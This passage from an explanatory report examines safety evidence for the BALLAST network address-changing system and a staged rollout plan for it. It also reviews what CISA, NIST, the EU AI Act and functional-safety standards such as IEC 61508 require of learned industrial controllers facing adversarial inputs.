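The safety evidence is limited because 50 half-hour runs total only 25 hours. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues calculate that the true chance of a violation could be as high as 5.8% per run, or about one violation every eight hours. The difference between zero and five violations also narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

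All the tests used an emulated network and a simulated process. The paper refers to the SWaT testbed, but used only recordings from it, as training data. The researchers plan tests with Siemens PLCs and expect preliminary results in early 2027. They also simulated an outdated forecasting model. When its assumed pump efficiency was wrong by 10%, there was one violation in 50 runs, and when several errors were combined there were five. The researchers acknowledge that a simpler rule, which allows address changes only when the process is close to its setpoint, might work nearly as well as BALLAST, but they did not compare the two.

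The same kind of veto could check a learned controller's valve commands, but refusing a command would be riskier than in BALLAST, where the old addresses keep working after a refusal. A valve that stays where it is may be in the wrong position, so the system would have to switch to the fallback when it refused a command.

For a new site, Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues propose two weeks of shadow running, then two weeks with wider safety margins and half as many address changes, and then full operation. Any violation in the middle phase returns the network to fixed addresses. The system must make 5,000 changes without a violation to pass that phase, but two weeks at half the normal frequency allow only about 3,800, so the phase would take closer to 19 days. A system that passes could still have a violation rate of 0.06%, or about one violation every three days at the normal frequency.

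### What guidance and law require

None of the main texts sets a numerical robustness threshold, and none treats a preprocessing defence as sufficient evidence of safety.

CISA's December 2025 guidance is voluntary. Besides staged testing and fallback thresholds, it recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI components, adding adversarial inputs to threat models, and regularly testing systems with simulated attacks. It also advises buyers to negotiate the right to switch off AI features in vendors' products. It does not discuss preprocessing defences. It notes that international AI standards mostly address office IT and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that apply in plants.

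NIST, the US standards institute, published an adversarial machine learning taxonomy in March 2025 that is also voluntary but more specific about defences. It lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the approaches that have held up best against manipulated inputs, and warns that stronger attacks have defeated many others. Randomised smoothing is the only preprocessing method on that list. A plant that relies on rounding, filtering or an autoencoder would therefore get little support from the taxonomy unless it added adaptive tests or a proof of robustness.

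Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model fail. Preprocessing or an output-comparison alarm could be such a measure, but the article does not define how much protection is enough. It also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and a fallback controller fits that description.

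These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates for high-risk systems, which are 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the standards committee time to finish its work. Developers who follow the resulting standards will be legally presumed to comply with the Act. Those standards may eventually define suitable robustness tests.

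Many learned controllers may fall outside the high-risk category. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production in general, so a distillation controller like ENEOS's would not count as high-risk under that heading. The Act's recitals also exclude components used only for cybersecurity, and this exclusion would probably cover many attack detectors.

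Functional-safety standards set numerical targets, but for a different kind of failure from those an attacker causes. At safety integrity level 2 of IEC 61508, for example, a safety function that acts only occasionally may fail between 0.1% and 1% of the times the plant needs it. Robust accuracy cannot be converted into such a figure, because an attacker who finds a working perturbation can use it every time. The software part of the standard's 2010 edition also advises against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above.

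ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses how AI could fit into this framework, including adversarial inputs. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI outside the safety function that can affect how often that function has to act. A learned controller with an independent safety system belongs in the second group.

This effect can be large. Suppose a safety system fails on 1% of demands and normally has to act once a year, so that an accident happens once in 100 years on average. If an attack on the controller forces the safety system to act every week, the average becomes about one accident in two years. Preprocessing could make such attacks harder. However, IEC 61511, the version of the standard for the process industries, limits the risk reduction a plant may claim for its ordinary control system to a factor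 of ten, and a preprocessing step inside that system would presumably fall under the same limit.
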